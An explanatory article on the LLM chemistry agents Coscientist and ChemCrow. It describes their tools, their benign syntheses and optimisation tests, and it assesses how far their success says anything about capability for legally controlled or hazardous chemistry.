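# Chemistry agents such as Coscientist and ChemCrow, and what their benign syntheses show about hazardous chemistry

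## What are chemistry agents, and what is inferred from their success?

Chemistry agents are software systems in which a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) plans or carries out chemical work by operating other programs and laboratory instruments. Two of them drew wide attention in 2023: Coscientist, built by chemists at Carnegie Mellon University, and ChemCrow, built by a group at EPFL in Lausanne and the University of Rochester. Both ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that year, and both led to real samples of harmless compounds. Chemistry is a dual-use field, meaning that its knowledge and equipment can serve legitimate and harmful ends, so each group also published an assessment of misuse. One might infer from these successes that a system able to make a harmless compound could also make a dangerous one.

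A language model by itself only returns text. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the task is complete. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) defines an agent by this exchange of observations and actions with an environment, which consists of a task and a set of tools. A tool is any program or instrument the agent can call, such as a web search, a program that predicts the product of a reaction, or a robot. In the widely used ReAct pattern, short for "reason and act", the model writes out what the next step should be before calling a tool, then reasons again from the result.

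Tools make up for known weaknesses of the model, which has no information from after its training and sometimes invents facts. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ChemCost, a benchmark that asks for the cost of a reaction's ingredients. The models it compares scored between 2.5% and 4.1% without tools and between 34.6% and 50.6% with them, counting estimates within a set margin of error as correct. More tools do not always help, though. On another benchmark, SciAgentBench, a configuration called OtherTools scored 21.0%, while the base configuration scored 28.6%. A result from a chemistry agent may therefore not hold for the same model with different tools.

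### Robots and remote laboratories

The simplest laboratory robot in this field is the liquid handler, which moves measured volumes of liquid between vials and the small wells of a plastic plate. Chemists normally control it by writing code. In *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article for the US National Science Foundation, Stoughton describes early exercises in which Coscientist wrote that code itself and had the robot draw coloured patterns in a 96-well plate.

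A cloud laboratory is a commercial automated laboratory that runs experiments its customers submit remotely as code. Customers design the experiments and analyse the data, while all physical handling takes place at the provider's site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, convened a working group on AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites a RAND count of 15 organisations running such facilities. A self-driving laboratory, which can also be a cloud laboratory, has software that chooses the next experiment from the results so far. According to the working group, cloud laboratories change who can access laboratory equipment, while self-driving laboratories change how experimental decisions are made.

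Li and colleagues propose a four-level scale for how much an agent does without people. At L1 the system assists a person or follows a fixed sequence. At L2 it revises its own plan based on computed results. At L3 it designs and runs a physical experiment and responds to what happens, without needing a person to approve the next step. At L4 it would choose its own research questions. They place ChemCrow at L2 and Coscientist at L3, and found no system at L4. AutoLabs, a later system that writes procedures ready for laboratory hardware, is at L2 because a person has to verify each procedure before the hardware starts.

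The scale measures who makes the decisions, not how good they are. Li and colleagues stress that a system may have the authority to finish an L3 workflow but do it unreliably, while a very accurate predictor of molecular properties may remain at L1.

### The stages of a synthesis

The first step in making a compound is choosing a target molecule, which may come from a chemist or from software that proposes molecules with the desired properties. The agent then has to identify the molecule's exact structure, usually by converting its name into a line of text that encodes the atoms and bonds. If it gets the structure wrong, it may plan a flawless synthesis of the wrong molecule.

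The next step is synthesis planning, which means working out which reactions lead to the target, in what order and under what conditions. Chemists often plan by retrosynthesis, reasoning backwards from the target to simpler compounds until they reach starting materials they can obtain, called precursors. Programs trained on databases of past reactions can now propose whole routes, but these are predictions until someone tries them. For a familiar compound, planning may only involve finding a published procedure and adapting it to the available equipment.

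The chemist then has to obtain materials that are pure enough, and for many substances, suppliers want to know who is buying and why. Demonstrations tend to skip this stage. According to Stoughton, the research team provided the chemicals in Coscientist's best-known experiment.

Running a reaction means combining the materials in the right amounts and order and keeping them at the right temperature for the right time. This is execution in the narrow sense, and a liquid handler with a heating and shaking module can do it on a small scale. The resulting mixture usually contains solvent, by-products and leftover starting material, and the chemist has to separate the product from them before using it in another reaction. Ramos and colleagues list multi-step reactions with purification between the steps among the recognised difficulties of automated chemistry.

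Chemists then check whether the product is what it should be, using instruments that measure, for instance, how a sample absorbs light or how heavy its molecules are. The readings need interpretation. Li and colleagues warn that one spectrum can fit several explanations, so an agent that settles on one too early may base later steps on a false result. Daniil Boiko, a member of the Coscientist team, did this analysis himself for the system's final samples.

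Any of these stages can fail, and repairing failures is a large part of practical chemistry. When the code Coscientist had written for a heating and shaking device produced an error, it could use the error message and the device's manual to correct the code. When a reaction gives no product, a chemist may have neither kind of help. Chemists then rely largely on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025), in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, count troubleshooting and anticipating problems as part of this knowledge. They also describe "hidden variables", unrecorded conditions that affect an experiment, such as seasonal changes in a laboratory's air. Training on published text would give a model little information about tacit knowledge or hidden variables.

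The risk of failure also compounds across stages. If each of seven stages succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole synthesis would succeed slightly less than half the time (0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48). Real stages are not independent, and nobody has measured such a uniform rate, but computational benchmarks show the same kind of drop. In the results Li and colleagues collect, models solved 21.2% to 28.5% of the sub-problems in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but only 1.5% to 7.7% of the complete problems. Newer models may well do better on both, but the gap still explains why success at one stage, or in a short synthesis, is weak evidence about a long one.

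### Which compounds are controlled

Benign chemistry here means the synthesis of compounds that are neither legally controlled nor unusually dangerous. Hazardous chemistry means the synthesis of compounds that are restricted by drug law or the Chemical Weapons Convention, or that are acutely toxic or explosive, whether or not those laws name them.

The Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, which it defines by purpose. An owner may lawfully hold a toxic chemical for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from Malaysia's occupational safety department, reproduces the treaty's list of these purposes: industry, agriculture, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

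Inspectors use three lists, called the Schedules, to decide where to look. Under the guidelines in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that have been used as weapons or closely resemble ones that have. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities for peaceful purposes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce on a large scale, some of which have been used as weapons. Precursors can appear on any of the three. According to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, the handbook's 2024 edition contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states have declared. The Schedules are not a definition of chemical weapons, as the annex notes, and making an unlisted toxic chemical as a weapon still breaks the treaty.

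National drug laws use other criteria. The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse, their accepted medical use and the dependence they cause. British law sorts them into three classes, A to C, by how harmful they are. Permission again depends on who holds the substance and why, so a licensed hospital may stock a drug that a private person may not possess.

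None of these systems ranks compounds by how hard they are to make. "Controlled" and "hazardous" are legal and toxicological labels, and the compounds they cover differ widely in the chemistry needed to make them. An agent's record on benign syntheses could therefore provide a good deal of evidence about its ability to make some of these compounds, but almost none about others.

Assessors can hardly find out whether an agent could make such a compound by letting it try. The law may forbid the synthesis, the product could injure staff or the public, and a successful test would leave behind a working procedure that somebody could steal. Assessors therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks used to estimate ability on a dangerous one. The accuracy of the estimate depends on transfer, the degree to which skill shown on the safe tasks is also present on the dangerous one. Substitutes have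 known limits in related work, such as the training of human inspectors. OPCW's working group concludes that immersive simulation cannot reproduce the skills inspectors acquire by handling real chemical warfare agents under controlled conditions, and that this live training should continue.

### The inference and its weak point

The reasoning from benign success to hazardous ability can be set out in three lines:

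1. The agent succeeds at benign synthesis.
2. Hazardous synthesis needs the same skills.
3. So the agent could carry out hazardous synthesis.

Published experiments support the first premise, at least for the compounds and conditions they tested. The rest of the argument depends on the shared-skills premise, which has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that benign and hazardous synthesis have some skills in common. This is plainly true, since bonds form by the same rules in both and a pipetting robot works the same way whatever the liquid, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The conclusion requires the strong reading, that hazardous synthesis needs no skills beyond those the agent has already shown, and no more reliability than it has shown.

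The strong reading has some support, since the treaty's own inspection system relies on a version of it. Plants that make certain unscheduled organic chemicals must also submit declarations and accept inspections, because their versatile production capabilities make them relevant to the treaty (UK government, 2016). Officials thus treat a capacity for ordinary chemistry as a reason for concern about prohibited chemistry. But they treat it only as a reason to inspect, which takes much less evidence than a finding that a plant could make a weapon.

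The history of illicit chemistry weighs against inferring hazardous capability from benign syntheses. The OPCW's working group attributes the past difficulty of making highly toxic chemicals illicitly to the need for extensive tacit knowledge, precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. The last three are not skills, so an agent could have all the relevant skills and still lack the materials or equipment. The group also judges that AI planning tools can lower the technical barriers to finding a route, which suggests that an agent's abilities may transfer well to planning a hazardous synthesis but poorly to carrying it out.

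Li and colleagues make the same doubt more precise by defining an agent's level of autonomy only relative to a domain, meaning a stated set of tasks, tools, instruments, resources and safety constraints. The level is the highest the agent reaches in at least a chosen fraction of the workflows drawn from that domain. If the target is a hazardous compound instead of a benign one, the materials, equipment and safety constraints may all change. The work would then belong to a new domain, in which the agent's level has not been measured. If the two kinds of chemistry do require different skills, an agent's failures at benign chemistry are also weaker evidence that it would fail at hazardous chemistry.

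"Could carry out" can also mean any of three claims, which need different evidence. The weakest is that the agent could plan a hazardous synthesis. This requires only that its ability to choose structures and routes transfer from benign to hazardous chemistry. Experts can judge a plan on paper, though with less certainty than an experiment would give.

The claim that the agent could execute the synthesis is much stronger, because it requires the agent's ability to transfer to every later stage and the materials and equipment to be available. Cloud laboratories separate design from handling. The OPCW's working group notes that a planning tool combined with remote execution could in principle let a user obtain a complex molecule without touching a precursor or an instrument. The user would still have to pass the provider's checks on customers and submitted jobs, and an agent's skill at chemistry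 doesn't show whether those checks would work.

The remaining claim is that the agent could help a person. The usual measure is uplift, or how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. An agent that cannot finish a synthesis may still provide uplift if it supplies the one thing its user lacks. A trained chemist with a good library may gain little even from an agent that can finish one. Gabe Gomes, who led the Coscientist team, made a similar claim about peaceful research. He told Stoughton that such systems can "significantly decrease the entry barrier for basically any field", and gave the example of a biologist with no training in the reactions concerned. He offered this as a prospect. Testing it would require comparing people who have the agent with similar people who do not, which cannot be done by demonstrating the agent working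 by itself.

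## What did Coscientist plan and carry out?

Carnegie Mellon was building a cloud laboratory with $50 million of equipment, which its users would have to control by writing code. Coscientist grew out of Gomes's fear that colleagues in chemistry and biology would not use it, as he recalled in *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*, a March 2026 interview in Scientific American. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, he saw a way to let them give instructions in plain English. Four weeks later, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described a working system. The peer-reviewed paper, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), followed in December and reported six kinds of test. The results describe what one agent could do with 2023 models.

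### A planner with four commands

The central part of Coscientist is the Planner, an instance of GPT-4 that receives the user's request as a chat message, for example "perform multiple Suzuki reactions". A system prompt, a fixed text placed before the conversation, lists the four commands the Planner can write. It also instructs the Planner to reason about its actions, search the internet, calculate all quantities and only then run the reaction. The Planner receives the result of each command as a new message.

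The GOOGLE command passes a question to the Web Searcher, a second language model that turns the question into search queries, reads web pages and returns a written answer. In the preprint version, the Web Searcher used the first ten search results and skipped PDF files, which include many journal articles.

The PYTHON command runs code and returns whatever the code prints, including error messages. This step uses no language model, and the code runs in an isolated environment so that it cannot damage the user's computer. The Planner uses the command mainly for calculations. In one run described in the preprint, its code needed a mathematics package that was missing. When the Planner received the error message, it rewrote the code without the package. This version ran but printed nothing, so the Planner added a print instruction.

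DOCUMENTATION returns passages from instrument manuals. GPT-4 needed these because its training data ended in September 2021 and contained nothing about newer equipment. For the OT-2, an Opentrons liquid handler, the team converted each of the manual's 14 sections into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. The software converts the Planner's question in the same way and returns the sections whose embeddings are closest to it. For the cloud laboratory's much larger manual, a separate instance of GPT-4 first condenses the relevant pages.

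EXPERIMENT sends finished code to the robot or the cloud laboratory. It can also return a written procedure for a person to follow. Any error message from the hardware goes back to the Planner.

### Planning seven common compounds

Boiko and colleagues first tested the search function separately, on seven compounds: acetaminophen (paracetamol), aspirin, ibuprofen, nitroaniline, phenolphthalein, ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. They asked each model for a detailed synthesis and graded the answers on this scale:

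| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Very detailed and chemically accurate procedure |
| 4 | Detailed and accurate, but without reagent quantities |
| 3 | Correct chemistry, but no step-by-step procedure |
| 2 | Extremely vague or unfeasible |
| 1 | Incorrect, or ignores the instructions |

Any score below 3 counted as a failure.

Among the models without web search, two versions of GPT-4 did best and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 came close. Falcon-40B-Instruct, then one of the strongest open models, failed in most cases. All of these models got the ibuprofen synthesis wrong. For nitroaniline, the obvious one-step reaction gives a mixture with very little of the intended product. Only the GPT-4 models avoided that reaction, and they did so only occasionally.

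Web search improved GPT-4's results considerably. With search, GPT-4 scored 5 in every trial for acetaminophen, aspirin, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein, and it was the only system to pass on ibuprofen, where it scored 3. It did worse than some models without search on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. The team suggested that models may not need search for these compounds because they are so common. GPT-3.5 with the same search function did worse than GPT-4, mainly because it did not follow the required output format. In the preprint, the team had still considered GPT-3.5 good enough for searching.

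These scores are for written plans, which the team did not carry out in the laboratory. The graders acknowledged that their scoring was subjective. The 3 for ibuprofen means that the chemistry was right but the plan lacked step-by-step instructions. All seven compounds have published preparations, so the test mostly measured whether a model could find a known procedure and reproduce it accurately. The results are little evidence of how a model would handle compounds whose procedures are hard to find.

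In one example from the preprint, the team asked for a plan to make the sweetener aspartame. The planned product lacked one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens), which made it a different compound. According to Boiko and colleagues, the model could correct the plan once it had a suitable example to work from.

### A chromatography run in a cloud laboratory

The next tests used Emerald Cloud Lab in California, which runs experiments written in its own Symbolic Lab Language. GPT-4 could not use this language unaided, so the agent relied on the lab's manual. It picked suitable functions from the manual every time it was given a plain description of a task, such as finding the molecular formulas of compounds in a sample. It could also find a named solvent in a catalogue of 1,110 stock samples.

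The agent then wrote a complete job for a high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) measurement, and the facility ran it. In HPLC, a pump pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column that separates its components. The sample here was a caffeine standard, a solution of known content. The facility's own software, not Coscientist, set the column, the solvents and the way the solvent mixture changed during the run.

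The code ran successfully, but the results showed that an air bubble had entered the instrument with the sample. Boiko and colleagues concluded that cloud laboratories need automated quality control and that improving the measurement would require further experiments. An agent that is told only that its job has finished can't detect a bubble. Newer models have a similar problem in software. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Crucible*, a benchmark of 1,078 chemistry tasks, that agents often submitted chemically invalid results after all their tools had run without error.

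The cloud-laboratory run was a measurement of a known substance, so it is evidence about operating remote equipment and not about making compounds there.

### Identifying three colours

In a task using the team's own liquid handler, the agent had to interpret a measurement to work out which of three wells in a plate held a red solution, which a yellow one and which a blue one. For this task, the team added a command that sends a plate to an instrument that measures how much light a sample absorbs at each wavelength.

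The preprint reproduces the whole exchange. The agent wrote code to move a little of each solution to a fresh plate and dilute it with water, then requested a measurement. The team replied with the name of the data file, a description of its layout and a hint to think first about how different colours absorb light. The agent then reasoned that a coloured solution absorbs the complementary colour. It wrote code to find the wavelength each sample absorbed most strongly, got 530, 430 and 630 nanometres, and correctly identified the samples as red, yellow and blue.

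The hint supplied the central idea of the solution, and nobody knows how often the agent would have succeeded without it. The logged prompt also named the three colours and the three wells where they might be, although the *Nature* article describes the task as one with no prior information. With only six possible arrangements, a blind guess would be right one time in six. Still, this is the only physical experiment Boiko and colleagues describe in which the agent prepared the samples, requested the measurement and interpreted the readings.

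### The Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings

Coscientist's best-known experiment consisted of two reactions, the Suzuki and the Sonogashira, which use a palladium catalyst to join carbon fragments. In both, one fragment comes from an aryl halide, a molecule with a flat carbon ring that carries an atom such as bromine or iodine. The other comes from a boronic acid in the Suzuki reaction and, in the Sonogashira reaction, from an alkyne, a molecule with a carbon-carbon triple bond. Chemists have used both reactions since the 1970s, and drug manufacturers rely on them heavily.

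The team gave the agent a plate of ready-made solutions. According to Chemistry World, they contained four aryl halides, one alkyne, one boronic acid, two palladium catalysts and two bases, plus a solvent. The prompt gave the location of each. A second, empty plate sat on a device that heats and shakes it. Choosing one halide, one partner for it (the alkyne or the boronic acid), one catalyst and one base gave 32 possible combinations (4 × 2 × 2 × 2), 16 of which had the right partner for a given reaction.

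The agent first searched the web for the two reactions, their usual conditions and the proportions of the ingredients. About half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia, and journals of the American Chemical Society and the Royal Society of Chemistry were also among its top five sources. It then chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. According to Stoughton, the agent designed the procedure in less than four minutes.

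Coscientist's choices varied when the team repeated the task. In one run it chose an aryl halide for its high reactivity, and in another it preferred a less toxic one. Part of this variation came from a setting that makes the model's output more random. No run contained a basic chemical mistake, such as choosing the boronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction.

The first version of the program used the wrong name for a function of the heating and shaking device, but the corrected version ran successfully. The correction had to come from the manual because the device came out after GPT-4's training data ended. The team analysed the products only after the run, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could respond to a failed reaction.

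The team used gas chromatography-mass spectrometry (GC-MS) to identify the products. The instrument vaporises a mixture and separates its components by how long they take to pass through a thin column. It then breaks each component's molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. Chemists can compare the exit time and the pattern of masses with those of a pure reference sample. The Suzuki mixture gave a signal at 9.53 minutes whose masses matched biphenyl, the expected product. The Sonogashira mixture gave a signal at 12.92 minutes with the right mass for the whole molecule and a fragment pattern that Boiko and colleagues called "very close" to the reference.

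This is good evidence that both products formed, but much weaker evidence that the procedure would be useful for making them, because sensitive instruments can detect a compound even when only a little of the starting material has reacted. Chemists usually want to know the isolated yield, which is the amount of product separated from the mixture as a percentage of the most that could have formed. A signal from an unseparated mixture does not give that figure or show that the product could be purified.

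The plate contained only a few possible ingredients, so the team also ran a purely computational test with more molecules to choose from. They asked the agent to search a database for starting compounds suited to five common types of reaction. The results varied by reaction type and from run to run.

### The optimisation game

Once a reaction works, chemists often vary the catalyst, base or solvent to raise the yield, using earlier results to decide what to try next. To test this skill without running thousands of experiments, Boiko and colleagues made a game from two published tables of measured yields. One table covers Suzuki reactions, and the other covers Buchwald-Hartwig reactions, which use palladium to join carbon to nitrogen. On each turn, the agent chose a set of conditions, explained the choice and then received the yield from the table.

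The agent had at most 20 turns, which the team gives as 5.2% of the possibilities in the Suzuki table and 6.9% in the Buchwald-Hartwig table. These percentages make sense if each game kept the starting compounds fixed. *Multimodal Transformer-based Model for Buchwald-Hartwig and Suzuki-Miyaura Reaction Yield Prediction* (2022) describes the Suzuki table as 5,760 reactions covering 15 pairs of starting compounds. That is 384 sets of conditions per pair, and 20 is 5.2% of 384. The Buchwald-Hartwig table combines 3 bases, 4 ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium and adjust its reactivity) and 24 additives, which gives 288 sets of conditions for each aryl halide, and 20 is 6.9% of 288.

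A yield of 62% may be excellent for one pair of compounds and poor for another, so the team scored each turn by its normalised advantage:

normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) / (maximum yield − average yield)

The average and maximum are taken over all the conditions available in the game. Suppose the average yield is 40%, the maximum is 95% and the agent's choice gives 62%. The choice is 22 points better than average, out of a possible 55, so its normalised advantage is 22/55 = 0.4. A normalised advantage of 1 means the agent found the best conditions, 0 means its choice matched the average, and a negative value means it did worse than average.

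The team also tracked the best score so far, called the normalised maximum advantage. If the next two choices in the example gave 35% and 78%, their scores would be about −0.09 and 0.69, so the best score would stay at 0.4 after the first and rise to 0.69 after the second. The best score can never fall, so only its rate of increase and final value matter.

The baseline was Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for this kind of search. It fits a model to the yields measured so far, then predicts the yields of untested conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. To select the next experiment, it balances trying conditions with high predicted yields against trying those with uncertain predictions. Unlike GPT-4, it includes no chemical knowledge unless somebody adds it.

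On the Suzuki table, GPT-4 did better than Bayesian optimisation on both measures for every pair of starting compounds. Its choices improved during a game, which suggests that it was using the results. In one version, the team gave it ten randomly chosen yields before the start, which improved its first guess, but both versions ended with about the same best score. GPT-3.5 produced few usable results because it often failed to write its choices in the required format. On the Buchwald-Hartwig table, GPT-4 did about equally well whether the team gave it compound names or text codes for their structures.

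The scoring makes the results look stronger than they are. Zero is the expected score of a single random choice, but a player who makes twenty random choices can keep the best one. If yields were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average would be 50% and the best of twenty random choices would be about 95%, which gives a normalised maximum advantage of about 0.9. Real tables contain more poor yields than good ones, which lowers that figure, but it remains well above zero. Bayesian optimisation may also have been a weak baseline over such a short run, since its individual choices scored around zero throughout the game. Boiko and colleagues suggested that it was exploring more, and recommended comparing the best scores instead of the individual ones.

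*Crucible* contains a similar game, partly built on the same two sources, but scores it more strictly. Liu and colleagues replace the average yield with the best yield expected from the same number of random choices, and count anything worse as 0. In the evenly spread example, an agent whose best yield was 96% would score 0.92 under the 2023 measure but only 0.16 under the stricter one. The best of the 14 models they tested scored 0.464, though they did not test the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The three models that did best overall on *Crucible* did relatively badly on the Suzuki games. They started with two well-known modern ligands and rarely tried an older, simpler one that gave the highest average yield in most of the games.

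The Coscientist group published a more complete comparison in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025). It tested 18 language-model configurations and six versions of Bayesian optimisation on six tables, with random choice as a baseline. On one table, random choice typically found conditions close to the best, so the methods were hard to distinguish. On the Buchwald-Hartwig table, which the team rated the most complex, the Anthropic and OpenAI models clearly beat Bayesian optimisation. On some other tables, Bayesian optimisation beat many of the language models. The 2023 result for GPT-4 therefore seems to have been more than an artefact of the scoring, but the advantage depends on the reaction and the model. *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis* (2025) also reports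 that GPT-4 did much worse on Buchwald-Hartwig reactions than on Suzuki reactions.

The answers may also have been in GPT-4's training data. The studies behind both tables came out in 2018, three years before that data ended, and OpenAI has not published what the data contained. Boiko and colleagues said they could not tell whether the tables were included, but argued that a model that knew them would have made better first guesses. This argument makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the best conditions, but it does not rule out partial recall, which might help only after a few results had narrowed the options.

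MacKnight and colleagues later found that newer models also did well on a recently published table that was unlikely to be in their training data. However, the table covered amide couplings, one of the most thoroughly studied reactions in medicinal chemistry, so a model could do well on it without having seen that table. For little-studied reactions, the group recommends Bayesian optimisation or giving the language model the key papers first. They point out that all these games use old data, and that the methods still need testing on reactions whose best conditions nobody knows.

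### What people supplied

In the coupling experiment, Boiko and colleagues wrote, "no human decision-making was involved", although people moved the plates by hand. This is a fair description of the time between the prompt and the end of the robot's run. Before and after it, people did a good deal of the work:

| Stage | Coscientist | Research team |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Chose among the aryl halides on the plate | Named the two reactions and selected the available ingredients |
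| Planning | Looked up conditions, chose ingredients, calculated volumes | Wrote the system prompt and provided the robot's manual |
| Obtaining materials | No part | Supplied the chemicals as prepared solutions in known positions |
| Running the reaction | Wrote and corrected the robot's program | Set up the equipment and moved the plates |
| Checking the product | No part | Analysed the mixtures and compared them with pure references |

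Moving the plates is the least important of these contributions, since it takes no chemical judgement and laboratories can buy robots that do it. The prepared solutions matter more, because with them the agent did not have to find a supplier, check purity, or weigh and dissolve solids. They also reduced the choice of ingredients to a short list that included everything needed for both reactions.

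The choice of reactions also made the task easier. Thousands of chemists have run Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, and an encyclopaedia article explains the basics. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto who works on laboratory automation, told Chemistry World the work showed that "data from the internet is enough to be able to plan chemical reactions". This was a notable result in 2023, but the evidence comes from reactions that the internet covers unusually well. Aspuru-Guzik also noted that Coscientist had not yet produced any published discoveries, and he wanted evidence that it was "very robust".

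There was little such evidence at the time. The coupling experiments involved only a handful of reactions. Gomes told the magazine that the system had since run more than 1,000 reactions in one weekend. This suggests that the equipment and software could work on a much larger scale, but the count does not show how many reactions succeeded or how often people stepped in. Other groups could not repeat the experiments with the original system because the team withheld its full code and prompts over safety concerns, though the journal's reviewers had access to the system and the team published a simpler version.

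Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* announced that a "non-organic intelligent system" had designed, planned and executed a chemistry experiment for the first time. Boiko and colleagues made a smaller claim in their article, calling the system a "proof of concept" and its work "(semi-)autonomous". They also cite earlier automated chemistry, including a robotic platform from 2019 that made organic compounds with the help of AI planning. Coscientist was new in using a general-purpose language model, which could start from one request in plain English, look up what it needed and write code for equipment it had not seen in training. Gomes told Chemistry World that reactions people had already done hundreds of times were safe to run without supervision, but that a person should stay involved when a task was new and its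 risks unknown.

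## What did ChemCrow plan and carry out?

Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) described a second agent in *ChemCrow* in April 2023, the same month as Coscientist's preprint. A peer-reviewed article, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), followed in May 2024. Coscientist had four general commands and took most of its chemistry from web pages and GPT-4, while ChemCrow gave GPT-4 many programs that specialists had already built for particular jobs, such as predicting a reaction's product. This design makes it harder to tell how much of ChemCrow's success was due to the language model.

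### The loop and the tools

ChemCrow's instructions to GPT-4 list each tool's name, purpose and required input. They also require GPT-4 to write in a fixed format based on the ReAct pattern. After the keyword "Thought", GPT-4 writes where the task stands and what should happen next. After "Action" it names a tool, and after "Action Input" it writes what the tool should work on, such as the name of a molecule. Text generation then pauses while the tool runs, and the result appears after "Observation". GPT-4 repeats these steps until it can write a final answer.

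Bran and colleagues count 18 tools, although their descriptions cover 19, including one that lets the agent put a question to the user:

| Group | Tools described | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | Search the web, search scientific papers, run Python code, ask the user |
| Molecule | 8 | Turn a name into a structure code or registry number, look up prices and patents, calculate weight, list the reactive groups in a molecule, compare two molecules, propose a small change to one |
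| Safety | 3 | Check a compound against lists of chemical weapons and explosives, summarise its hazards |
| Reaction | 4 | Name a type of reaction, predict a product, plan a route, run the route on a robot |

Most of the molecule tools are simple look-ups or calculations, but the important reaction tools are themselves AI systems. The product predictor and the route planner both use RXN for Chemistry, an IBM service whose models specialise in chemical reactions. Given the text code for a target molecule, the planner searches for a route and then converts each reaction into a list of actions with quantities, temperatures and times. GPT-4 therefore only has to choose the planner and give it the correct structure, without working out how to make the target.

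### From a request to a sample of DEET

One of the requests was "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent". The request named no compound, so the agent searched for one and chose DEET, the active ingredient in many commercial repellents. It then converted the name into a structure code, gave it to the planner and called the execution tool. The safety tools ran automatically, as they do whenever a user asks for a synthesis.

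The execution tool sends the planned actions to RoboRXN, a robotic laboratory that IBM Research operates over the internet. RoboRXN checks the actions before running them and often returns errors such as "not enough solvent" or "invalid purify action". A person would normally correct these errors, but in ChemCrow a language model reads the messages, changes the procedure (for example, by adding solvent), and resubmits it until RoboRXN finds no more errors. The tool then asks the user for permission to start.

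In the DEET run, the robot combined two starting materials in a solvent and stirred them for an hour at 25°C. After a wash with water, a small sample went through a liquid chromatograph connected to a mass spectrometer. DEET should give a signal at a mass of 192, and the instrument detected one at 192.14.

The agent did not learn this from the execution tool, whose last output is a message that the run has started. The repair routine would not have revealed a missing product either, because the errors Bran and colleagues quote concern only whether the robot can run a procedure. Like Coscientist's couplings, the run therefore did not test recovery from a failed reaction.

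### Four products from two types of reaction

The other three products, Schreiner's, Ricci's and Takemoto's catalysts, were already known. All three are thiourea organocatalysts, small carbon-based molecules that speed up reactions without a metal. For one of them, the user asked the agent to find a thiourea catalyst for the Diels-Alder reaction, a common way of building rings of carbon atoms, and then to make it. Bran and colleagues report that all four runs gave the expected compound.

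The experimental procedures in the supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* show how similar the runs were. All three catalysts came from the same reaction and shared one starting material; only the other ingredient changed. The four successes, including DEET, cover two types of reaction. Each synthesis took a single step, so the robot never had to purify a product for use in a further reaction.

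The supplement gives only masses as evidence of what formed. A matching mass is good evidence when the starting materials are known and the reaction is reliable, as here. But molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement have the same mass. Ricci's and Takemoto's catalysts, for instance, each have a mirror-image form that this measurement cannot distinguish from the intended one. The supplement reports no yields, and the samples of the three catalysts came straight from the reaction mixture. None of the runs could have made more than about two-thirds of a gram, based on the listed volumes and concentrations. Bran and colleagues do not report testing the catalysts in a Diels-Alder reaction.

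Purification seems to have been a weak point of the automated process. ChemCrow's written plan for Takemoto's catalyst called for 0.2 ml of solvent and ended with instructions to concentrate and purify the product. The procedure the robot followed used about 15 ml of solvent and omitted both final steps. The extra solvent is consistent with the kind of repair described above. Another plan, reproduced in the preprint by Bran and colleagues, includes a software message saying that the purification step could not be converted into an instruction for the robot.

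IBM let the team use the robotic platform only for the syntheses the team reported, and Bran and colleagues say that human operators and chemists exercise a "heavy level of review and control" on any automated platform. Outsiders can check only part of the work. The robot folder in *chemcrow-runs*, ur-whitelab's public collection of runs, has files for DEET and Takemoto's catalyst but none for the other two compounds. The free software package, ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow*, lacks some of the original tools because of restrictions on outside services, and its developers warn that it won't reproduce the article's results.

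### A new light-absorbing molecule

The only new compound in the study was a chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at particular wavelengths. The aim was for it to absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres, in the near ultraviolet. Bran and colleagues present this case as a collaboration between people and the agent, and people did a large share of the work.

The team gave ChemCrow a published table of 20,247 measurements of chromophores in different solvents and asked it to clean the data, train a statistical model on them and report the model's error. ChemCrow wrote and ran the code for this, using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The model's predictions had a typical error of 37 nanometres.

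The agent then had to choose from a pool of 35 candidates. According to the supplement, a program generated molecules by applying 50 standard reaction rules to materials that the robotic laboratory had in stock. Filters then removed any molecule found in patents or in PubChem, a large public database, and kept only those for which IBM's planner could find a route from the available materials. Any molecule the agent chose would therefore have been new and probably possible to make.

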